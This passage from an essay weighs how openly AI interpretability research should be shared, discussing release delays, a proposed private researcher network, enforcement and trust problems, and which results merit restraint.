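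Delaying the public release of a method like the Jacobian lens after the paper appears would achieve very little, because individuals can make lenses at home. To control the method, Anthropic would have had to withhold the explanation as well as the code. But a few outsiders can find mistakes if they test the work during a short delay before publication, and this keeps the benefits of openness. Anthropic did roughly this when it commissioned reviews.

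Soares's network would extend that kind of sharing to much more research. Members from different organisations would share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Others in the 2023 debate suggested confidentiality agreements, lists of approved people, and a private forum with different levels of security. They wanted researchers to try these arrangements early rather than invent them in a hurry after a dangerous discovery.

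A promise is hard to enforce when members work for companies that build frontier models. An engineer who learns why a model fails can't easily forget it when designing the next one. Someone would also have to decide who is trustworthy, probably by looking for a job at a known organisation or a reference from a member. People who learned the field from free tutorials would be the least likely to have either. Some of the outside criticism of dictionaries might never have happened under such a system.

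How people describe open research also carries some risk. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz incorrectly told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had solved the black-box problem of AI models. Policymakers can check such claims when researchers publish their failures and the limits of their tools along with their successes. If researchers shared this work only within a private network, policymakers would have only what its members chose to announce.

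The policies can also apply to different parts of the same project. A team that finds a way to make training much cheaper could keep that result within a small group and still publish a dictionary it made. A team that builds a monitor could publish its error rates and training method but keep the working copy private. I see little reason for either precaution with most dictionaries of small open models, because the weights are already public and outside testing has been so useful. The case for restraint is stronger when a result would help someone build a better model or recover dangerous knowledge from models that people have already downloaded.
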